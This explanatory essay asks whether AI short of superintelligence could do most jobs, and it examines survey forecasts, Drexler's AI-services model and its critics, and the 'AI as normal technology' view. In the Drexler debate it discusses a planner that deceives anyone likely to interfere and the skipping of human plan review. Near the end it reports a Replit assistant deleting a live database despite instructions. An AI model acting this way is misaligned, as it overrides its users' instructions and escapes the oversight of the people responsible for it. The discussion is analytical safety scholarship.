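# Whether AI can do most jobs without superintelligence, and what follows for safety priorities

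## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does a good deal of work that employers used to pay people to do, and many people expect it to take over most of the rest. Some of them think this would require superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Others think much less capable systems could do most jobs, perhaps for decades before superintelligence exists. If the second group is right, people working on AI safety, the effort to keep AI from causing serious harm, may need to change what they work on first.

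People who hold the second view usually make three claims, none of which implies the next. The possibility claim is that AI short of superintelligence could do most jobs. The order claim is that it will do so long before superintelligence exists. The priority claim is that safety work should therefore focus on such systems.

AI could become able to do most jobs without being superintelligent, yet superintelligence could still arrive before AI is actually doing most jobs. AI research is itself a job, and mostly a desk job, so systems able to do most jobs could presumably do it too. If they improved AI fast enough, superintelligence might arrive while most employers were still working out how to use the earlier systems. In *built for broad benefit*, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within the next few years. The scenario also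 assumes that such research would quickly lead to superintelligence, which is a further forecast.

The order claim also needs a number, because "well before" could mean two years or fifty. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked AI researchers and theorists to suppose that machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and to estimate how likely machines were to then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Only 170 of the 549 people approached replied, and the 29 from a list of the most cited authors gave lower estimates, 5% and 50%. These guesses are old, but a respondent with the median view would accept the order claim if it meant a gap of two years and probably reject it if it meant thirty.

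Even if superintelligence comes thirty years after AI that can do most jobs, someone could still argue that safety work should focus on superintelligence, because a failure there might be permanent and the research might need all thirty years. To conclude from the order of arrival which problem should take priority, we need further premises about how bad the various harms would be and how much early work can do about them. Some of those premises are value judgements.

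Public arguments about AI tend to leave these connecting assumptions unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On jobs and human extinction, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims, and rarely about present facts. They left about 40% of their definitions unstated. In one comparison, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the losses would correct themselves without policy intervention and whether the transition's benefits would outweigh its harms.

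### Levels of ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in 2014: an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes systems that are only slightly better than people or that excel in only a few domains. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans, and one of its four routes to superintelligence is through large collectives of AI systems. This complicates the order claim, because a hundred thousand AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction) might together meet the paper's definition even if no single agent greatly exceeded a skilled person.

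Human-level AI can do roughly what a skilled person can do, without greatly exceeding people across the board. Researchers and companies often call something close to this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus about what it means. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes one standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures AI against it with tests adapted from human psychology. The paper specifies that this is "human-level" and not "economy-level" AI, so a high score would not directly predict how much work AI takes over.

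Narrow AI does one kind of task, or a few very similar ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks. The classic narrow system is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue could not readily apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. The chatbots and agents of 2026 are general-purpose. The term describes the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them, so a general-purpose system can be mediocre at everything it does.

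### Defining advanced AI by the work it does

Some definitions of human-level AI are based on jobs rather than mental abilities. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. In a passage that the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces, Nilsson wrote that to pass, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and that the fraction of jobs machines could acceptably perform would measure progress. His sample of 22 job titles includes financial examiner, paralegal, proofreader and computer programmer, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and farm worker. About half of the jobs need hands or a physical presence. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard. He replied that humans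 do all of those things, and asked, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) also ranks the test as more demanding than getting a robot through a university degree.

In a passage Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argued that his test should be passed by general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, not by a collection of special-purpose machines. Later definitions dropped that condition. In the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), human-level machine intelligence exists once machines are "collectively" better than the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks, so a large enough collection of narrow systems would qualify.

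The best-known work-based definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because the systems must outperform people, not just do the job acceptably, but looser because they only have to do so at "most" work. The charter does not say whether manual work counts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that work-based definitions reduce scientific and social questions to an economic metric. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, doubts that comparison with people is the right measure. He argues that a new technology often transforms a process rather than repeating what people did, so human-level ability may have little bearing on whether it replaces them.

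All such definitions use two further distinctions. A task is one unit of work, such as reconciling an account, while a job is the bundle of tasks and responsibilities that an employer pays one person for. Automation means that AI does the work in place of a person, and augmentation means that AI helps a person do it. Nilsson, in *The Future of Work*, drew much the same distinction between "strong" AI, meant to automate every task humans can perform, including physical ones, and "weak" AI, meant only to help. The same system can both automate and augment work in one office. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* notes that a worker's value may rise or fall as AI takes over some of their tasks.

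### What "most jobs" can mean

Müller and Bostrom admitted in hindsight that they should perhaps have specified what they meant by "most", including whether they meant most professions or the professions most people work in. An invented economy of 100 workers shows how much the difference matters.

Forty of the workers have desk jobs, in eight occupations of five people each, such as programmers, paralegals and proofreaders. The other sixty do manual or in-person work, in four occupations of fifteen people each, as cleaners, home health aides, cooks and builders. Every worker has ten tasks of equal length, for a total of 1,000. An AI can do nine of the ten tasks in seven of the desk occupations and five of the ten in the eighth. In the manual and in-person occupations it can do two of the ten, record-keeping and ordering. The AI counts as able to do a job if it can do at least nine of the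 ten tasks, which is a generous rule, since somebody still has to do the tenth.

| Reading of "most jobs" | What the AI can do | Share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 315 + 25 + 120 = 460 of 1,000 tasks | 46% | No |
| Most desk jobs | 35 of 40 desk jobs | 87.5% | Yes |
| Most occupations | 7 of 12 occupations | 58% | Yes |
| Most workers, manual included | 35 of 100 workers' jobs | 35% | No |

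Small changes to the assumptions reverse some of these answers but not others. If the AI learns a third task in each manual job, its share of tasks rises to 52%, but the number of jobs it can do stays at 35. If desk workers earn twice what manual workers earn, the AI's original 46% of tasks makes up 57% of the work by pay, which could count as most economically valuable work under OpenAI's charter. Without robots, the AI cannot do the jobs of more than 40 workers in 100, however good it becomes at desk work. On the fourth reading, then, even the order claim is less certain than it looks, because a system could be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, which concerns thinking, before anyone had built machines to clean the rooms.

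Surveys of researchers show the same sensitivity. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would have an even chance of being able to automate 90% and 99% of the tasks humans are paid for. The median answers were 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a wider gap in an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents gave an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and by 2116 that they could do so for every *occupation*.

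Those dates are now outdated, but the gap between them is still informative because the two questions look nearly equivalent. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it. They suggest that respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have considered whether anyone would adopt the machines rather than whether the machines could do the work, although the wording told them not to. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may have made people more cautious.

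Forecasters have since tried tighter wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Participants in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, which sounds at least as hard. Careful wording evidently does not remove the disagreement, and the choice of forecasters probably matters more here than the definition.

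"Most jobs" also needs a date. About 80% of the workforce farmed two centuries ago, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, and only a few percent do today. Machines with little or no intelligence took over most of the jobs of 1800, and people moved into other work. The possibility claim is therefore close to trivial if it means that technology can remove most of the jobs that exist at a given time. It is strong only if AI can also do the new jobs that people would otherwise move into.

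### Uneven ability

The abilities of AI systems in late 2026 are too uneven to place on a single scale with one mark for human level. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats that include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Yet AI agents still fail most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance work that clients had commissioned.

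Researchers call this profile "jagged", and experts have forecast it poorly. Respondents to a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and solve long-standing open problems in mathematics in 27, but it solved such problems in about three. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed mathematical problems that need novel insight, along with household work by robots, among the things general-purpose AI could not do. The mathematics entry was out of date before the year ended.

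An overall score hides how uneven an AI's abilities are. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, it scored 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. No person who scored 57 would have that mix of results. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that AI systems also fail differently from people. A student who gets a bad mark can notice the weakness and work around it, whereas a model may keep proposing invalid chess positions even when it has chess software loaded that could check them. Knowing what good programmers are usually good at is therefore a poor guide for a manager trying to predict what an AI that programs well will get wrong.

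*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human ability is itself a collection of specialised skills, so we should not expect machines to have the same mix, and that the speed at which a system learns new tasks is a better measure. This may be right for engineers choosing a research goal, but it is less helpful for questions about jobs, because employers designed jobs around the mix of skills that people have. It is also still largely unknown how a particular weakness affects a system's performance at work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which divides ability into ten faculties, predicts that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long projects, but acknowledges that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links.

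Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains, so a system with uneven abilities can fall short of it because of a few persistent weaknesses, however far it exceeds people elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI run that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Each flaw could let an ordinary user take control of a machine. A system that can do this may still be unable to do a receptionist's job.

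## The view that many AI services could do the work without a superintelligent agent

Even if every AI system has gaps in what it can do, many different systems together might cover most human work. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) bases a model of advanced AI, called Comprehensive AI Services, on this idea. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had centred on a single machine that improves itself until it far outstrips people and then pursues its own goals. Drexler thought nobody would need to build such a machine to get the work done.

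Drexler expects AI services to reach a superintelligent level, both at individual tasks and as a whole. His model leaves out the unified agent, meaning one system that holds all the abilities, rewrites itself and acts in the world for its own long-term ends. Drexler therefore gives only partial support to the view that AI could do most jobs without superintelligence. His full collection of services would count as superintelligent under the definition that Genewein and colleagues use, which allows for collectives. But he does support the narrower claim that the work would not require a superintelligent agent.

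### How the model works

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A typical service delivers a limited result, with limited resources, in a limited time. His main example is translation, where the system takes in a text, returns a translation, and is then finished. Extensive knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry might improve its translations, and Drexler does not object to it having more of this knowledge than any human. The system would still have no reason to plan beyond the end of the document, because nothing that happens afterwards counts towards its performance.

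Drexler also argues that developers who optimise a system hard for one task, and who care about computing costs, will strip out abilities the task does not need. An efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, he wrote, just as a race car cannot carry a load of passengers.

Drexler expects developers to improve most AI from outside, so that the system doing a job is not also redesigning itself. The manufacturer of a self-driving car, for example, can collect driving data from the whole fleet, train a better version centrally, test it and send it to every car.

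A fixed set of services would miss any job nobody had anticipated, so the collection also needs a service that builds new services. It would take a request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build and test the result, and monitor it in use. Drexler pictures the range of possible tasks as a floor and each service as a tile. A request that falls into a gap drops to a slower and more expensive layer that makes a new tile. Building services also consists of tasks that AI can gradually take over, and in this model that is how AI speeds up AI research. With this layer, the collection can eventually do anything a person can do. Drexler says the "comprehensive" in his model's name means in effect what "general" means in artificial general intelligence.

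A collection of AI services able to do anything need not be an agent. Drexler's argument for this draws on a theorem in decision theory by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if maximising a single numerical score, called a utility function. An individual service can meet those conditions trivially, since a system that acts only once cannot contradict itself. But the theorem does not carry over to groups. Two builders bidding against each other for a contract may each be consistent without the pair maximising any single score. Similarly, a collection of services could include some that propose plans and others that compete to find fault with them, and a client could consult either side. The argument does not rule out agent-like behaviour, and Drexler says that a risky form of it could emerge from services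 interacting.

Drexler applies the model to a standard worry about superintelligence. In an earlier paper, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer, and pointed out that the instruction does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Drexler replies that no sensible developer would treat cancer research as one task for one system to learn. The work includes designing experiments, modelling cells, comparing rival proposals, allocating funding and treating patients. Law and research ethics already require people to approve several of these steps. Different services would do each part, and none would have the overall goal of curing cancer by whatever means worked.

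He offers this both as a description of how AI was developing and as advice about how to develop it. He does not claim that services are safe, since they could help criminals, and companies could use them to make products that harm people who enjoy them. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, and expects someone to build such agents eventually unless others actively prevent it.

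### Ngo's test

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo was sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions. But he was broadly sympathetic to the claim that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs significantly before anyone builds a single superhuman system. By that he meant one system that at least matches the best humans at almost every kind of mental work. He suggested that AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as people do, and that the same might happen in other professions.

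In a later discussion of how long "significantly before" might be, Ngo proposed a test. It starts from a list of difficult desk jobs, such as lawyer, doctor, speechwriter, chief executive, engineer, scientist and accountant. A job counts as automatable once a publicly accessible AI service meets either of two conditions:

- it lets an equally skilled person do the job just as well in less than 25% of the time a specialist used to need;
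- it lets someone with little skill or training do the job in about the time a specialist used to need.

Ngo claimed that over 75% of the listed jobs could be automated within 75% of the time it would take to develop the single superhuman system. He said he had chosen the percentages arbitrarily.

Suppose the superhuman system arrives in January 2030, 11 years after January 2019. Three quarters of that time is 8.25 years, so AI would have to take over the jobs by April 2027, at least two years and nine months before the system arrives. If the system arrives in January 2040, the wait is 21 years, and AI would have to take over the jobs by October 2034, at least five years and three months before the system.

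One participant objected that a short gap would make Ngo's claim much less striking, even if it proved correct. Ngo replied that a test in years would mostly reflect people's forecasts of when the superhuman system would arrive, and would reveal little about Drexler's model. That is a fair reason to judge the model by proportions, but someone deciding what to prepare for needs the number of years. If the superhuman system arrived in 2030, Ngo's claim could hold with a gap of less than three years.

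The definition of "automatable" is also broad. Both conditions leave a person in the job, so the test counts much augmentation as automation. A lawyer's job would pass if AI let the lawyer do in ten hours what used to take fifty, whether the firm then employed fewer lawyers or took on more cases. Passing the test would show that AI can do or speed up most of the work in difficult desk jobs, but not that it could do those jobs by itself, and the test doesn't cover manual work.

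Ngo suggested that AI would handle ordinary professional work through imitation while its general reasoning lagged behind. By late 2026, something closer to the reverse had happened. AI was proving open conjectures, while agents still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. This counts against the mechanism he suggested, but his claim about timing could still come true through a different one.

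### Objections and Drexler's replies

Most of Ngo's criticisms come from a dilemma. Powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, but combining weak ones into something that can compete with a unified system is also hard.

Ngo doubted that complex tasks divide as neatly as Drexler's model requires. To write his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from reading and conversation and revised as he went. He could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. Ngo accepted that an advanced system may have parts, but he argued that training finds better parts than engineers can specify, and that people may be unable to say what each part does. Drexler's model requires each service to do a known task. Ngo remarked that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one.

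Drexler answers that human organisations already divide up work to do things no individual could, and that a single system doing the same work would need the same divisions inside it, where nobody could see them. He cites a 2017 translation system in which a managing component passed sentence fragments to a few networks from a pool of thousands. The networks had the same design and specialised spontaneously during training. This is good evidence that division of labour is useful. But Drexler himself calls these unplanned specialities "peculiar", so the example also supports Ngo's point that the most effective divisions may not be ones people would choose or recognise.

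Rohin Shah, another safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of the report, raised a related objection. He argued that with enough data, computing power and model capacity, a single system trained "end to end", from raw input to finished result without dividing the problem up in advance, will beat a structured collection of services at any particular task. Collections would come first because they need less of all three. Unified systems would then outperform them on one task after another, while people used new collections for even harder tasks. Ngo added that humans use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so many separate services would duplicate each other's abilities.

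In correspondence with Shah, Drexler called the supposed advantage of unified agents an illusion of simplicity. He argued that whatever lets a unified system combine its abilities should also let separate services work together. He thought that fields such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek have few direct links because of the tasks themselves, not the limits of human minds. Shah suspected that the lack of links did reflect those limits, but admitted that he did not know how to argue for this. Shah also agreed that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

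The next dispute is about people's place in the system. Ngo expects firms to remove them to be more efficient. If a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate services would then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended instruction such as maximising shareholder value.

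Drexler accepts that AI will take control where speed is decisive, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. He argues that strategy is different, because slow human deliberation can be compatible with fast action. American planners, for example, took years to work out a nuclear strategy that allows for a response within minutes. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a hurried executive can choose one by instinct. He expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them. This explains why executives would want to stay, but not why shareholders would keep paying them. It also leaves out the many company decisions that are neither split-second nor strategic. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that a merged system of this kind would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats.

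Some part of the collection has to decide which services to use and in what order. Ngo argues that this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor long plans, so it would be far less bounded than a translator. If it had goals, it could use every other service to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case the disagreement is again about whether the divided version could compete. *From AGI to ASI* raises a similar possibility without an overseer. Drawing on philosophical work about group agency, Genewein and colleagues suggest that a fully automated corporation might have motivational states distinct from those of its AI agents. They base this on an analogy with human groups and do not report having observed it.

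In the discussion under Shah's summary, Shah and the computer scientist Wei Dai considered a simple overseer made of two services, one that thinks for an hour and produces a plan and another that carries out the plan's next step. Both services are bounded, and Shah first thought that together they would not seek power or resources in the way theorists fear agents would. Dai asked why the one-hour limit would stop the planner from proposing a cure for cancer that involved deceiving anyone likely to interfere. Shah conceded that the plan could include harmful steps even if the service had no long-term goals. He still thought the problem would be easier to deal with in this setup, because people can read a plan before anyone acts on it. Dai had already pointed out that someone in a hurry to build a powerful system could skip that check. The protection therefore depends on people staying involved,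 and Ngo expects competition to prevent that.

Drexler hopes that powerful services will arrive early enough before dangerous agents to give defenders time to prepare using those services. Dai also did not see why there would be such a gap, since someone could connect the services into an agent, or ask them to design one, as soon as they were good enough. Shah had an intuition that long-term planning is harder to build than other abilities, but he agreed that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to settle the question.

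Ngo concluded that the model may describe the early steps towards advanced AI well but the later, more dangerous period badly. He also argued, with less confidence, that technical safety researchers should still focus on unified agents.

### What developers built

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019. A month later OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, and within a few years people were using one model to translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. The report had not led readers to expect this. Drexler had written that generality was "a challenge, not a default" in AI systems, and had asked why anyone would expect an advantage from training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. His argument from efficiency also failed, because companies found it worthwhile to run models with a huge range of abilities, even though any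 given task leaves most of them unused.

After GPT-4 came out in 2023, Drexler commented on most sections of the report. He acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas a single general technology was now providing many distinct services. He thought this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that unified agents would be more complex to build. General agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and he still expected people to develop them, although he saw little value in doing so. He also found it "far from reassuring" that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily act out the worst kind of agent. The sympathetic essay *how and why to read drexler on ai* lists questions he has left underexplored, including when people might still want agents.

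Drexler nevertheless judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well. He argued that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions. In 2025 he went further in *AI Prospects*, writing that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role." But if one general model playing a hundred roles counts as a hundred services, almost any useful AI would fit Drexler's model, which would no longer predict much about how developers will build AI. Ngo complained in 2019 that the notion of a "service" was too vague to apply to much more powerful technology.

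The original idea of AI as a collection of services still has supporters. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a society of domain specialists that could offer many of the benefits of general AI without one all-knowing model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that general ability may first appear across a network of agents, which might together do a financial analysis that none could do alone. It expects this to happen later if connecting and deploying agents remains costly. These are proposals and hypotheses, and the products people use give them only mixed support. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems of cooperating agents over a single ever-larger model, cites the coding agents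 Codex and Claude Code as early examples, but both run on general-purpose models.

People use such agents in a way that is closer to what Drexler described. A programmer typically gives a coding agent one job, lets it work for a while in a restricted environment and checks the result. The next job is usually a separate run. *AIE 2026 Q1 report* (2026), a trade publication from AI Engineer, describes engineers moving from writing code by hand to supervising "sandboxed execution loops". Developers also still do most of a model's training before they release it, so the system that does the work is mostly separate from the process that improves it.

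In his exchange with Drexler, Shah separated two questions that the original report tended to treat together: whether AI systems would be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque, and whether integrated systems would pursue long-term goals. The models behind the agents of 2026 are integrated and opaque, yet people mostly use them for bounded tasks, a combination Shah thought plausible. But the bounds now come mainly from the instructions, permissions and time limits that users set, and much less from the model's abilities. The design of Drexler's race car kept it from carrying a load of passengers, whoever was driving. By contrast, a general model that reviews a contract in one run may be able to find security flaws in an operating system in the next. A company can also make a bounded run open-ended by giving the agent a standing goal and leaving it switched on.

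## The view that AI will change work at the pace of institutions

Drexler and his critics disagreed about what developers would build. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the future of work depends less on this than on how long people and institutions take to adapt. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. By "normal," they meant that AI will probably spread through society as earlier powerful technologies such as electricity and the internet did, and that people can and should stay in control of it.

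The essay's description of AI, its prediction and its recommendations are hard to separate. The slow change it predicts depends partly on people following its recommendations, for instance by refusing to let AI systems own and run companies. Narayanan and Kapoor call their prediction the median outcome and give no probabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

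### From a better model to a changed economy

Their argument rests on a causal model with four stages. Narayanan illustrated it with software engineering in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning. First, researchers improve what AI models can do. Then companies turn those capabilities into products, such as coding agents. In the third stage, early adoption, users find out what the products are good for. Programmers began with "vibe coding", letting AI write software and barely looking at the code, and later moved to more careful methods for serious projects. The last stage is structural adaptation, when organisations, industries and laws change to suit the technology.

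Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades, and said it had not really started even in software. He speculated about what it might involve if agents could write programs of ten million lines without filling them with bugs. It might then make little sense for billions of people to share one piece of software. Each team could have its own, and companies might write software in-house instead of buying it.

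Changes like that often need many people to act together, which is one of the authors' main reasons for expecting them to be slow. They argue that users' habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while institutions can stay stuck for decades. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Even after a better model is released, someone has to connect it to a firm's existing systems and give it the unwritten knowledge of doctors or lawyers, and legislators would have to rewrite rules that forbid some uses, often for good reasons.

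The authors therefore say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's confidence in their view. This is consistent, but it means that test scores can hardly count as evidence for or against the view. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, gives a separate reason to discount such scores, which is that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work.

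Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a tool, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they report that almost a year after its more capable "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to a thinking model automatically when a question needed one, and use of these models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a success for product design. It also shows that an obstacle that looks like slow human habit can disappear quickly when a company changes the product.

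### The electric factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the arrival of electricity in factories. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else, but this did not bring the gains they expected. Because wires could carry power anywhere in the factory, each machine could instead have its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work required and organise the whole factory around an assembly line. Narayanan says this took 40 years and also required new labour laws and new ways of training, hiring and firing workers. He concludes that AI agents will not be "drop-in replacements" for workers either.

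The economic historian Paul David gave much the same explanation in 1990 for why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* applies David's paper to AI. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing did not jump until the 1920s, when it was about five percentage points higher than in the decade before. David could statistically attribute about half of that increase to electric motors. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) cites, found that the gains from steam also came slowly, only after 1830.

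Some of the delay in David's account came mainly from costs, rather than from learning to reorganise. Electricity became cheap enough for many factories only after about 1914, and owners had little reason to abandon buildings that still worked. The redesigned factory spread when cheap power, ageing plant and a building boom coincided. An employer who adopts AI has no steam plant to scrap, so the 40-year figure is weak evidence of how long AI will take. The largest gains came after firms redesigned the work, and that pattern seems more likely to apply to AI.

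In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare generative AI with the electric generator, or dynamo, the light bulb, which raised productivity until everyone had one, and the microscope, which made further discoveries easier. They find features of both the dynamo and the microscope in generative AI, so the dynamo alone may not be the best comparison. If AI helps people invent, it could shorten the second stage of Narayanan and Kapoor's model, in which capabilities become products, but it is less obvious how it would speed up a change in labour law.

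### Why an accurate agent can be a poor substitute

In the keynote, Narayanan divided software work into three layers. "Decide" includes finding out what customers need and planning what to build. "Execute" is writing and debugging code. "Deliver" includes testing the software, fitting it into customers' systems, maintaining it, and understanding it well enough to be accountable for it. He said AI was compressing only the middle layer, which had been perhaps a third of the work, so even instant coding would leave the other two thirds. He said engineers would become more like crane operators, controlling a machine that does the heavy lifting. The fraction is a rough estimate, and the argument doesn't rule out AI getting better at planning and testing.

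Narayanan also thinks that unreliability explains part of the gap between what people could use AI for and what they do use it for. Two agents could both score 70% on a standard test but differ in how predictably they fail. If one always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a firm can give it those tasks and keep the rest. If the other fails unpredictably on three attempts in ten, whatever the task, someone has to check all of its work.

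*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which Narayanan co-wrote, uses a measure that distinguishes the two agents. The researchers run each task several times and compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The first agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, so *p* is 1 or 0 and it scores 1. The second has a *p* of 0.7 on every task, so it scores 0.16.

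The paper has twelve such measures, in four groups:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result each time, by similar steps and at similar cost;
- robustness, or whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or a customer says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription";
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence indicates when it will succeed;
- safety, which here means how often it breaks set rules and how serious the results are.

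Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks, which required web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 simulated airline customer-service cases, in which agents could issue refunds or change bookings. Accuracy rose sharply over about 24 months of releases, but Narayanan put the rise in reliability at only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their results more closely. They remained inconsistent, however, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

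The overall reliability score probably understates the progress. It leaves out safety, which improved, because the researchers did not want an average to hide rare disasters. Two robustness measures make up two ninths of the score, and they had little room to rise because most models were already close to the maximum. The poor consistency is harder to dismiss, although the two tests, each run with one agent set-up, cover only a small part of working life.

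Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and being automated. A coding agent whose work an engineer reviews is not automated, and conventional software that moves money between bank accounts is not general-purpose. Narayanan does not say how serious the consequences must be, which makes the rule hard to test. The rule also describes only what works well, and firms can ignore it. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

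### Four separate achievements

In the keynote, Narayanan described self-improving AI, human-like AI, economically capable AI and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which implies any other. Many people in the field instead expect superintelligence and an economic upheaval to follow almost automatically from self-improving AI, which several AI companies say they are racing to build.

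Narayanan said a company could claim that its AI improves itself if the system proposes changes to its own design, tests them and keeps the ones that work. Researchers have automated such searches for years. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI would be a much larger step. Narayanan expects early self-improvement to help most where success is easy to measure, as with speed and efficiency. He doubts it would produce the judgement and creativity needed for human-like AI, because nobody knows how to score those qualities.

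He and Kapoor helped to test this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents the central question of an unpublished AI paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for computing. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A repeat of one project with a different model and agent software had similar results.

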